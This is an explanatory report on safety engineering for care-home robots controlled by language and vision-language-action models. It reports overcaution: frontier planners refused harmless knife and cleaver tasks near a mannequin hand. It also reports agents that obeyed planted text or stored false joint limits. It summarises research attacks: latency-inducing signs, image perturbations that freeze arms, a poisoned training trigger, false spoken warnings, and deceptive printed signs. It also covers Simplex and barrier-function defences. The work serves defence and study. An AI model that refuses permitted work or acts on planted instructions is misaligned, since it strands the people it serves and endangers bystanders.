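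Asynchronous execution can recover much of the loss. With a 200-millisecond delay, it raised π0.5's success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. But the robot then acts on old information, which may be worse than pausing when people are nearby. It can also run out of queued movements. *DynamicVLA* (2026), which presents a VLA for handling moving objects, reports stable performance under moderate extra delay, but with longer delays the robot had to wait between chunks and succeeded less often.

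An attacker can make the delays much longer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, found that certain readable text in the camera's view made models write far longer reasoning chains before answering. Across 3,000 road images, the worst combination of text and model increased response time by a factor of 6.96. In a smaller comparison, random text had almost no effect. With the text printed on a sign about two metres from a robot vehicle's camera, the three models took 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03 times as long as usual. This test measured response time and output length in a static indoor scene, so it doesn't show what a moving vehicle would have done.

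Whether such a slowdown matters depends on the rest of the system. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey, give a simple formula for a system whose stages run one after another:

new response time = T × [1 + f × (A − 1)]

T is the normal response time, f is the share of it spent in the stage under attack, and A is the factor by which the attack slows that stage. Suppose the drinks robot normally responds in four seconds, three of them in the planner, so f is 0.75, and the motion controller waits at most ten seconds. A slowdown of 4.74 gives 4 × (1 + 0.75 × 3.74), or about 15 seconds, and the robot misses the deadline. A slowdown of 2.06 gives about seven seconds, which is within the limit, so the same sign could stall one robot and only delay another.

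The designer decides what the robot does after a missed deadline. Gu and colleagues cite a simulated driving study in which a delay attack led to crashes about 95% of the time. They point out that with a fallback to a safe stop, a comparable delay would interrupt service instead of causing a crash. The timer should be in the motion controller, because a planner stuck in its own reasoning can't be relied on to detect the missed deadline. A hard limit on the length of the reasoning chain also helps, though it will sometimes cut off reasoning the robot needed.

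A VLA can keep producing output when some of its input is missing. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) blacked out or froze one camera on robots controlled by π0.5 and GR00T, and the models kept sending movement commands. With π0.5's wrist camera black from the start of a simulated task, the average commanded movement was still 88% of its normal size. In ten trials on a real arm with the other camera blacked out, the robot finished the task nine times, but in two of those it touched something it shouldn't have. A designer can't assume that a robot will stop when a camera fails, so the controller has to check that the images are recent and usable, and stop the robot if they aren't.

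### Models that produce no movement

Some VLAs have an output that means "do nothing" or "the sequence is finished." *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered camera images so that models would produce this output whatever the instruction was. Each pixel changed by at most 4 levels on a scale of 255. The altered images froze OpenVLA 95.4% of the time, SpatialVLA 73.3% and π0 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze SpatialVLA or π0, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to freeze most models.

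The experiments took place entirely in simulation, and the attack needed full access to the model's parameters. Anyone can get that access if a robot runs an unmodified open-weight model. No one appears to have published a repeat of the attack on newer models such as π0.5, GR00T N1.7 or MolmoAct2. The 76.2% rate therefore applies only to the three older models tested, and the rate for current ones is unknown.

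The freeze also tends to sustain itself. Wang and colleagues explain that a frozen robot keeps the same camera view, whereas an attack that causes wrong movements often shifts the camera, which spoils the altered image. They add that people and monitors can mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task. In functional safety terms, that would be an undetected failure.

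*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a related attack on a newer model, smolVLA, through its training data. The researchers added a small number of poisoned examples to the training set for a task with Lego bricks. The model then worked normally until a trigger word appeared in its instructions, when it sent the arm to a fixed position. The aim was to deny service, but the arm has to travel to that position first, and a drinks robot could spill the tea on the way.

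A robot can also cause harm by colliding with something before it stalls. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes tests in which attackers placed obstacles to block an arm's possible movements. With five obstacles, π0.5's success rate fell to zero. The VLAs often slowed down near an obstacle, drifted into it, and then oscillated or locked up. A carer who arrived after the robot locked up would see no sign that it had hit anything, unless it had recorded its contacts.

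### False alarms that halt the robot

A robot should usually stop when someone shouts a warning, which gives an attacker an easy way to stop it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this on a simulated home robot. At each decision point, the model received a picture of a room, a household task and a transcript of the microphone audio, then chose one of 25 actions. Steinberg and Gal inserted short, ordinary safety warnings into the transcript. They didn't need to defeat any safeguard, because halting would have been right if the warnings had been true.

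The study covered four models, seven system prompts and three ways of routing speech. Steinberg and Gal call all seven prompts defences, but one is a baseline that tells the model to trust audio. The 98.3% success rate they highlight is for Gemini-3-Flash alone, when it received three different warnings at once. A single warning halted it 74.2% of the time, and the same warning given three times halted it 80.0% of the time. GPT-5-Nano halted 64.6% of the time with one warning and 96.7% with two different ones. These figures are averages over the six most effective warnings. In some conditions, individual warnings reached 100% on Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL. Google and OpenAI have since released newer generations of models.

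Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. That is good practice when the evidence comes from separate sensors, such as a smoke detector and a thermometer. But here all the warnings came through one microphone, so whoever controlled the sound controlled all the evidence. This kind of common-cause failure also undermines a second copy of the planner.

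One defence is to prompt the model to treat all audio as unreliable. With the five most effective warnings, this reduced the average rate of false stops across the four models from 67.6% under the baseline prompt to 11.7%. But under the sceptical prompt, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. GPT-5-Nano had the lowest rate of false stops, at 1.7%, and responded to only 0.6% of genuine hazards.

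Scepticism also turned some of the stops into other delays. Under the same prompt, Qwen3-VL's rate of false stops fell from 84% to 10%, but in another 88% of trials the robot acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task, so 98% of trials were still disrupted. Qwen3-VL often paused in this way even without a false alarm, and subtracting those pauses leaves an increase of 31.5 percentage points due to the attack.

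Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption rather than prevent it. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini-3-Flash, which the attack disrupted in only 5% of trials under the sceptical prompt. The loss of hazard response is harder to dismiss, because it affected all four models. It is less clear how much hazard response the milder prompts would preserve, since the paper's main results give hazard figures only for the strictest prompt.

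Better prompt wording probably won't resolve the conflict, since a true warning and a false one can produce identical transcripts. A prompt to obey only registered voices still left an average false-stop rate of 57.8%, because the model can't recognise a voice from text. Removing safety training from Qwen3-VL didn't help either. The modified version halted for 14.5% of the warnings, compared with 13.8% for the original.

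Routing made more difference. The table shows how often a single warning halted each model, averaged over all the warnings and prompts.

| Model | Operator has a separate text channel | Operator and bystanders share an audio transcript | Audio transcript labels the operator as verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3.9% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 2.2% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 3.7% | 11.8% | 4.9% |
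| Qwen3-VL | 3.0% | 12.2% | 14.0% |

The false warnings succeeded 2.2 to 3.9% of the time when the operator's commands arrived as text, compared with 4.9 to 14% when the commands arrived as audio. Labelling the speakers clearly helped only InternVL3.5. However, the paper describes the text setup inconsistently. In the methods section, the false warning still arrives as overheard audio, but in the discussion it is part of the operator's text message. The first setup would support giving operators their own channel, while the second would show only that models give more weight to audio than to text.

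Even the lower rates are too high if an attacker can keep trying. At 3% per attempt, 30 independent attempts would have a 60% chance of halting the robot at least once. Real attempts on the same model in the same room wouldn't be fully independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

### When a stall is benign

These stalls can be called benign because a motionless robot has little energy to hurt anyone with. This was clearly true in Alpha's corrupted-text episodes. A late cup of tea is also a much smaller problem than a scald. If every disruption left the drinks robot parked at the counter and calling a carer, the designer would have done well.

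But if a resident relies on the same robot to bring her walking frame, a stall could leave her trying to cross the room without it. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that making a robot unavailable at a critical time can matter as much as making it do something dangerous. It also notes that researchers have studied few direct attacks on execution and availability, though they have proposed many defences at that level. Some of those defences act only after an earlier corruption has interrupted the service.

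A stall at a random moment has only about a 2% chance of happening while the cup is above Mrs Hall, but an attacker who can see the robot can wait for that moment every time. An average freeze rate does not measure this risk.

Repeated false stops might also lead staff to press "resume" without looking, an effect Steinberg and Gal warn of but didn't measure. Suppose the home has one genuine spoken warning a month, and false alarms halt the robot five times a day. Staff would then deal with about 150 false stops for every real one. If they stopped checking, the false stops would have disabled a protection, which is part of the definition of a dangerous failure.

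So a stall has to meet conditions before it counts as a safe failure, and they vary with its cause:

| Cause of the stall | What keeps the robot in a safe state | How staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected plan | The controller completes the safe exit for the current phase without a new plan | The robot calls after a fixed number of rejections |
| Late or missing output | The controller brakes before its stored movements run out | A timer outside the planner expires |
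| No movement from the model | The controller moves the cup clear if it is above someone | A separate check finds that the task is unfinished |
| False alarm | The halt follows the safe exit for the current phase | The robot reports what triggered the halt, so someone can check it |

### A stop channel separate from overheard speech

Steinberg and Gal recommend treating audio as untrusted and not leaving safety-critical decisions to the language model alone. They suggest verifying voices before transcription, adding hardware interlocks, or using a separate classifier. They didn't test any of these.

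The most important step for the drinks robot is to add a stop channel that bypasses both the microphone and the planner. Carers could carry pendants that signal a simple controller directly, and the controller would run the safe exit for the current phase. The red emergency button would keep its own overriding stop. Because the pendants and the button don't depend on overheard speech, the designer can limit how such speech affects the robot without making it harder for staff to stop it.

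Mrs Hall has no pendant, though, and neither does a visitor who sees a child run towards the robot. If the robot obeyed only verified voices, it would ignore them both. Verification is better suited to commands that make the robot do more, such as starting, resuming or changing its destination. A warning from anyone could still restrict the robot. For example, it could slow to 0.2 m/s for ten seconds while the controller checks the scanner and the motor temperature, and alert a carer if the warnings continue.

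A false warning would then delay the robot by about eight seconds in a corridor, because it would cover two metres instead of ten. An attacker who kept repeating the warning could stretch a 20-metre trip from 20 seconds to 100, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't stop the robot. However, slowing down may not be enough when a resident has noticed something the sensors can't detect, such as the robot taking tea to the wrong person. A separate channel therefore reduces the conflict between availability and hazard response but doesn't eliminate it.

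Wireless pendants create a smaller version of the same conflict. If the robot stops whenever it loses the pendant's signal, a flat battery or a jammer can stall it, but if it carries on, a carer may press a button that no longer works. Stopping is usually better, as long as the robot follows the safe exit for its current phase and has a fixed button that works without the radio.

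## Disruptions that make the robot act harmfully

If the parser rejects a plan, the drinks robot stays at the counter. Suppose a corrupted planner instead outputs a well-formed plan to take tea to Mr Ellis, who chokes on thin liquids and could be killed by the drink. The parser accepts the plan because every required field is present. The skill library contains "drive to" and "put down". The motion controller finds a clear route to Mr Ellis's chair, the wheels stay under 1.0 m/s, and the protective scanner detects nobody too close. The robot delivers the tea even though all of these checks work correctly.

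Corrupted reasoning is dangerous when it still produces a fluent plan, because nothing in the plan itself would cause later components to reject it. The error shows only when the plan is compared with outside facts, such as Mr Ellis's care record or the carer's original request. Unless some component makes that comparison, the robot can carry out a harmful plan and nothing will detect the error.

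### One wrong name in the reasoning chain

A single wrong name can divert a robot from its task. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this on DeepThinkVLA, a VLA that writes a reasoning chain and then computes ten steps of movement at a time from the chain, the instruction and the camera images. The model controlled a simulated arm on the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, part of a standard benchmark for tabletop manipulation. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, with a stove, cabinet, bowl and wine bottle, so only the text specifies which task the arm should do.

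To corrupt a text, the researchers exchanged the names of objects for others from a list of 29 and left everything else alone. They ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions:

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Correct chain supplied by the researchers | 59.3% |

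Corrupting the reasoning chain while leaving the instruction and images correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. The rate fell much further when the instruction was corrupted and the model wrote its own chain from it. Replacing that chain with a correct one raised the rate by 47.8 points, but it was still 38.0 points lower than in runs with no corruption.

Before running that condition, Trinh and colleagues recorded a prediction that the remaining gap would be 5 to 15 points, but it was larger. Designers therefore need to check both the instruction and the reasoning chain. A filter on carers' requests would miss a corrupted chain, and a monitor that reads only the chain might find nothing wrong while a corrupted instruction diverted the arm from its task.

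The 47.8 points don't measure how much a correct chain contributes by itself, since the same step also removed a false one. The recovery also varied by task, from 86.7 points for turning on the stove to 10.0 for putting the wine bottle on the rack. With only ten tasks, a different selection could shift the average noticeably.

The experiment also measured task success, not injury, and there were no people in the simulated scene. An episode succeeded if the simulator registered the intended goal, such as the stove being on. An arm that seized the wrong object would receive the same score as one that hovered until time ran out.

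Recordings of five episodes give a hint about which of these happened. In all five, the task was to turn on the stove, but the corrupted chain named a different object. In three episodes, that object wasn't in the scene (a basket, a moka pot and milk), and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm went for it. In one of those two, the arm never touched the stove's knob and handled other objects until the episode ran out of steps.

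Five episodes of one task can only suggest a pattern. If it holds, a deliberate attacker could probably cause a larger effect than the 20.8 points, because most of the objects named on the list were not in the scene, and an attacker would presumably name one that was. On the drinks round, that might be the bottle of cleaning fluid next to the kettle.

The researchers had earlier tested the swap and six other corruptions of the chain on forty LIBERO tasks. The swap did the most damage, lowering average success from 95.4% to 87.0%. Four of the others changed the average by about a point or less: reordering the sentences, reversing direction words such as "left" and "right", using filler text, and replacing half of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. Replacing every token at random lowered success by 5.3 points overall and by 16.5 points on LIBERO-Goal. A plausible but false plan,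 written by another language model (Llama-3.1-70B) told to include wrong targets and directions, lowered average success by only 0.5 points.

That last figure fits poorly with the claim that fluent corruption is the dangerous kind, because the rewritten plan was surely the most convincing of the seven. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the rewrite did little harm because it kept naming objects that were in the scene. But in the five recordings, the arm went wrong precisely when the false name matched a real object. Perhaps the rewrites still mentioned the correct object often enough to guide the arm, though the paper doesn't test this.

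A fluent but false reasoning chain passes the format checks, but it affects the robot's movement only if it changes something the movement depends on. In DeepThinkVLA, that seems to be the names of objects. Other models vary in how closely they follow their chains. *TRAP* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the chain through the camera image. The corrupted chain was enough to redirect MolmoAct and GraspVLA but had less effect on InstructVLA.

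### Harm rates for current models

DeepThinkVLA is a small research model. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, all released in September 2026, by giving them direct control of a robot arm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm.

Most of the tasks involve no attacker. The exceptions are the injection tasks, 12 in simulation and two on the physical arm, in which an attacker has planted instructions in the scene. In the other tasks, some requests are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are reasonable but need a careful route, such as moving a cup past a laptop. Sometimes a hand or a pet gets in the way after the robot has picked something up, and sometimes the robot has to account for an allergy the user mentioned two requests earlier.

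Without the gates that Zhu and colleagues go on to propose, the models' harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%:

| Planner | All simulated tasks (276 runs) | Simulated injection tasks (36 runs) | All physical tasks (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 0 harmful | 2 harmful (15.38%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0 harmful | 2 harmful (15.38%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1 harmful | 5 harmful (38.46%) |
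| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 0 harmful | Not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not run | Not run | 3 harmful (23.08%) |
| Grok 4.7 | Not run | Not run | 10 harmful (76.92%) |

The two ends of the range aren't comparable, since one comes from 276 simulated runs and the other from 13 physical ones. Zhu and colleagues also count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand without dropping it, or trying to grasp the dangerous object in a task the robot should have refused. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a harm rate of 11% doesn't mean that 11% of runs would injure someone.

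The injection tasks rarely led to harm. Across four planners, one of 144 simulated runs was harmful. In that run, GPT-6.1 Sol followed text on a tablet screen and lifted a knife instead of a bottle of ketchup. None of the ten physical injection runs was harmful. PokeBot's RoboAPI, a commercial robot-control service tested on a separate set of 13 tasks, caused harm in two of six injection runs, but its arm moved so erratically that the planted text may not have been the reason.

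The other 275 harmful runs in simulation involved no planted instruction, so a designer who prepares only for attackers would miss most of the harm that RoboRisk found. The leading models did worst on reasonable requests that needed a careful route. GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 52.38% of those runs and GPT-6 Astra in 31.75%. On the physical arm, GPT-6 Astra responded to a genuine request with a fluent, executable plan that carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip.

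In the physical runs, however, every planner except Grok 4.7 declined two tasks without moving the robot's arm. One task was to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand, and the other was to place a knife near the hand. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the planners that had declined started work at once. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had safely completed 16 of 18 runs of the cleaver task and its variants.

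Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious near people. This caution avoids harm when there is a knife on the table, but a drinks robot has to approach people to do its job. If its planner starts refusing to act when Mrs Hall comes into view, the robot could stall in front of her with a full cup, even though its reasoning was never corrupted.

### Corrupted text that the agent has to read

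Results for planted text were much worse in another benchmark from November 2026. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested coding agents that control a robot arm by writing and running programs and can also read files and email. The benchmark has 36 tasks in settings such as an office and a laboratory. Sun and Zhang ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested one of them, GPT-6 Astra, at three levels of reasoning effort.

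Overall attack success ranged from 72.22% to 94.29%, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode. The term "attack success" is slightly misleading because many of the tasks have no attacker. The percentages are consistent with a split of 17 tasks in which a well-meaning user hasn't noticed a hazard, eight in which the user is malicious, and 11 in which someone else has planted text. On the planted-text tasks, attack success was 81.82% or 90.91% for every model and setting, which corresponds to nine or ten of the 11 tasks.

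GPT-6 Astra resisted all 36 simulated injection runs in RoboRisk but failed to resist at least nine of 11 in the coding-agent tasks. The type of text probably explains much of the difference. In RoboRisk, the planted text is an instruction unrelated to the job, such as to move a candle when the user wants an apple in a basket. In the coding-agent tasks, the model has to read the corrupted email, software update or driver output to do its job, and some of the text is disguised as information about the robot. A model can ignore an unrelated command and still do its job, but it has less reason to doubt information that seems to be part of the task.

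The scoring also differs. Some of the planted text gives false limits for the robot's joints, and Sun and Zhang count such an attack as successful once the agent has saved the false setting, even if the arm hasn't moved. In their example, a false limit reduces how far a joint can turn, and it would still apply in later sessions. The drinks robot's arm might then be unable to reach the side table. This failure would be a stall, even though it began with fluent false content that the agent had accepted days earlier.

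Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a physical arm, once each, and GPT-6 Astra produced the harmful outcome every time. In two, it got water on a bare computer memory module while doing what the user had asked. In the other three, it drew prohibited images or text on request, which counts as harm in the benchmark but not under the IEC definition. None of the five involved planted text, so the high injection rates come only from simulation.

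Misleading text can also come from the surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed deceptive signs in view of agents that land drones, track objects from the air and drive vehicles. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the attacks' success rates reached 95.5% for object tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing. The unsafe decisions included landing in an inappropriate place and driving into another vehicle. Printed signs also overrode the navigation of a small robotic car in a university building.

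Those tests used GPT-4o and InternVL, which are much less capable than the models in RoboRisk. The RoboRisk results suggest that newer models are better at ignoring text in the scene, but they aren't conclusive because RoboRisk's notes and labels had fixed wording, while Burbano and colleagues searched for the signs that worked best.

### A wrong object or a dangerous motion

A robot arm that picks up cream cheese instead of turning on a stove has failed its task, but it may not have endangered anyone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *ANNIE*, noting that a stall may not be a safety violation either. They define three classes of safety violation based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people.

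| Class | What the robot does | Example on the drinks round |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Brings a hazardous tool too close to a person | The arm swings a bread knife towards a carer at the counter |
| Dangerous | Moves itself or an object too fast near a person, or has the gripper in the wrong state | The gripper opens while the cup is above Mrs Hall's lap |
| Risky | Touches something off limits when nobody is within reach | The elbow knocks a lamp off a table in an empty lounge |

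In functional safety, all three classes can be dangerous failures, not just the one called "dangerous", because the IEC definition of harm includes damage to property.

These classes depend on how the robot moves, not on whether it chose the right object. A robot that picks up the wrong empty mug and sets it down gently violates none of them, while one that takes the right cup to the right person but swings it past her face at full speed commits a violation even though it completes its task. The failures behind the 20.8-point drop in success in the name-swap experiment could therefore include many violations or none.

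The classes also miss some serious harm, such as when the robot brings Mr Ellis his tea at a safe speed, with a steady grip and without touching anything it shouldn't. A designer needs these limits for the motion and a separate analysis of what the robot delivers and to whom.

Huang and colleagues used the classes to score attacks that altered the camera images of two small robot-control models, ACT and Baku, in nine simulated scenarios. Averaging their results by task gives success rates of about 72% for critical violations, 52% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones. These averages don't match the 52%, 67% and 50% given in the paper's introduction. The rates varied widely within a class. In the scenario closest to the drinks round, placing a cup on a plate, the attack succeeded 10% of the time on Baku and 20% on ACT.

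The attackers had full access to the models. When they had to work through a substitute model in a test on ACT, their success rate dropped from 50% to 10%. The researchers also replayed corrupted movements on a real robot arm that was supposed to cut an apple. In four of ten trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved toward them.

With ACT, the corrupted movements were smooth and stayed close to the normal ones, so a limit on sudden acceleration would probably not have stopped them, just as a parser accepts a false plan that is well-formed. A minimum distance between the knife and the person would be more useful, because it applies however smoothly the arm moves.

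### Sorting disruptions by form

The evidence suggests that malformed, missing or alarming input tends to stall the robot, while fluent but false content tends to make it act. The table shows cases that fit this pattern and exceptions to it.

| Form of disruption | Usual outcome | Evidence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed plan text | Stall | A schema check rejected the language model's corrupted plans in Joy's experiment | DeepThinkVLA kept working with random tokens in its reasoning chain |
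| Late or missing input | Stall, if the controller waits for new output | Robots in synchronous mode paused between movements | Robots in asynchronous mode carried on with old movements, and π0.5 kept moving with a camera blacked out |
| False alarm | Stall | Spoken warnings halted all four models in Steinberg and Gal's study | Cruise's robotaxi treated an impact as a reason to pull over |
| Wrong name in the reasoning chain | Failed task, sometimes by acting on the wrong object | The swap cost 20.8 points in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues | The arm often completed the task anyway, notably when the named object wasn't in the scene |
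| Planted command or false fact | Harmful action, if the agent has to read the text for its job | At least nine of 11 attacks succeeded in tests by Sun and Zhang | Models in RoboRisk avoided harm in 143 of 144 simulated injection runs, and a false joint limit can end in a stall |
| Altered camera image | Either | Huang and colleagues steered an arm towards a person | Small changes to the image often froze older VLAs |

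Malformed reasoning stalls a robot only if the designer adds a check that detects it and stops the robot. DeepThinkVLA has no schema check on its reasoning chain, and it still completed 80.2% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks when every token in the chain was replaced at random. That is a good result for those tasks, but it also means the arm keeps moving when its reasoning is gibberish.

Altered images don't fit the rule well, because an image that freezes an arm and one that steers it towards a person can both look normal to a human observer. The effect depends on the output the attacker was aiming for, so a designer should assume that an altered camera image could do either.

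The effects of an alarm are also less predictable than the rule implies, because the designer may have chosen a response that involves movement. A false alarm could make the drinks robot withdraw its arm at the wrong moment.

Some agents accept a harmful instruction but can't carry it out. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave older models openly hazardous instructions in a simulated home. When the instructions were to harm a person, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a complete plan 62.67% of the time but carried it out only 0.22% of the time. The same model completed about 70% of harmless instructions, so poor general ability doesn't explain a gap this large. The simulator may have lacked some actions the harmful plans needed, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge in general terms.

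An agent's inability to complete harmful tasks offers little protection as models improve. In Sun and Zhang's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to reach the unsafe outcome in 27.78% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 5.71% at high effort, and it refused no tasks at either setting. Weak agents can also cause harm through their mistakes. GPT-6 Luna had the highest harm rate of the four planners in the RoboRisk simulation, partly because it knocked over objects and collided with people. Zhu and colleagues left it out of the physical tests after it moved the real arm unpredictably.

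When a harmful plan fails, the assessor should find out what stopped it. A check that rejected the plan would probably do so again. But if the gripper slipped off a bottle of cleaning fluid, the robot failed by luck, and with a better gripper or a newer model it could succeed. The assessor should record that run as a dangerous failure even though nobody was hurt.

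## Building a safety function that does not depend on the reasoning

A safety function must be designed to stop a harmful plan even when the planner's model of the scene is wrong. It can't rely on luck, such as a gripper slipping off a bottle of cleaning fluid. The robot needs a second, much simpler controller that can reach a safe state using its own measurements, and a rule for when that controller takes over.

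### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement predates language models by decades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets factories upgrade control software without stopping production. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a line manager rejected an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last attempt to modify the code had taken the whole process down. Under Simplex, new software can run the process while a trusted controller stands by. The team demonstrated this with a computer that balanced a pendulum, and invited audiences to add bugs to the balancing software, but the bugs couldn't degrade the control.

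The same idea works for anything engineers can't verify, including people. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A designer can treat a planner the same way.

On the drinks robot, the unverified high-performance controller is the planner together with its skills or VLA. The verified one is a short program that can brake the wheels, retrace the arm's path and hold the cup level. It can't deliver tea, and it doesn't need to. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, Simplex doesn't require the two controllers to offer the same functions. Between them sits the switching logic, which repeats four steps many times a second:

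1. Measure the robot's state and the space around it.
2. Predict the state at the next check if the robot carries out the planner's command.
3. Work out whether the simple controller could still reach a safe state from there.
4. If it could, pass the command on. If not, hand control to the simple controller now.

Under Sha's rule, the logic rejects any command that might take the system outside its stability margin and accepts all others, without checking whether any command is sensible. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its main flight software is complex, while its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

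An arm's return path can become blocked even if the robot does nothing wrong, for example when Mrs Hall leans forward. Before the cup goes over her, the logic should therefore check that the return path is clear and that the battery has enough charge to complete the movement. If either check fails, it should prevent the movement.

### Simplex with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, had a small neural network drive a wheeled rover in a 20-metre corridor. A simple controller used laser measurements to define three zones around the rover. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s for obstacles in the outermost zone and 1.0 m/s for those in the middle zone. It stopped the rover for obstacles in the innermost zone, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard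 box in front of the rover, the stop triggered within one 100-millisecond measurement cycle.

The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The zones cut the speed wherever the walls were close, and the rover finished the course without a full stop. The researchers acknowledge that this was a mild test, since the attacker could only multiply the network's output.

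Simplex can only let the learned controller enter states from which the simple controller has a certified recovery. If engineers underestimate that region, Simplex interrupts a robot that was in no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem and proposes switching between several simple controllers. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, this kept the system safe despite injected faults, and it also protected a controller that had learned by imitation.

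There is less evidence for language models. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) put a Simplex switch around a driving VLA in simulation, but neither of the switch's triggers fired on the 16 test routes. The safety system's only effect came from limits on steering and throttle that applied all the time. The fallback also used perfect information about where other road users were, which no real car has. Yu and colleagues propose a Simplex-style interceptor for software agents. It caught the violations they had observed, but they tested it only by replaying recorded failures. None of this work shows how the switch performs when a current frontier model directs a robot near people.

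### How much distance a stop needs

For the drinks robot's wheels, the third step in the cycle becomes a question about distance. The robot travels at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s²:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 m

Braking takes 0.5 seconds, so the whole stop takes 0.7 seconds. A person walking briskly towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m in that time. The simple controller must start responding when the person is at least 0.45 + 1.12 = 1.57 m away. The designer still has to add margins for measurement error, worn brakes and an outstretched hand.

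| Case | Robot travels | Person walks | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| Gentler braking, 1 m/s² | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| Robot moving at 0.2 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.48 m | 0.53 m |
| Reaction takes 3 seconds | 3.25 m | 5.60 m | 8.85 m |
| Reaction takes 20 seconds | 20.25 m | 32.80 m | 53.05 m |

Gentler braking keeps the tea in the cup but needs another metre or so to stop. Two simple controllers help here. One brakes gently if the robot detects a person more than 2.62 m away, and the other brakes hard, perhaps spilling some tea, if someone steps out closer than that.

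In the last row, the decision to stop waits 20 seconds for a general-purpose model, and the robot needs 53 metres of clear corridor, which few care homes have. Slowing the robot to 0.2 m/s only reduces the distance to about 36 m, because the person covers 32 m of it. Most people would step aside long before then, but a resident with poor eyesight might not, so a safety function can't depend on people moving out of the way.

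Even a much faster model is too slow to make this decision. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs in which a reasoning loop runs about once a second beside a fast filter on the robot's movements. With a one-second reaction time, the drinks robot would need 3.65 m. The reasoning loop is better suited to questions that can wait, such as whether to accept a delivery.

### Changing a command instead of stopping

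Stopping whenever something is close would make the robot nearly useless in a crowded lounge. A control barrier function lets the controller correct a command by just enough to keep it safe. It is a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller allows a command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast h would change under that command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The rule lets h fall faster in safer states and not at all at the boundary, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. If the planner's command breaks the rule, the controller sends the nearest command that satisfies it.

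Suppose the robot is driving straight at a cabinet and has to stay 0.5 m away. If d is the distance to the cabinet, then h = d − 0.5. Driving forward at speed v reduces d at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v. With the simple choice α(h) = γh, the rule becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 0.5)

With γ set to 1 per second, the controller changes the commands like this:

| Distance to cabinet | Planner's command | Highest speed allowed | Command sent |
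|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m | Reverse at 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m/s forward | Reverse at 0.3 m/s |

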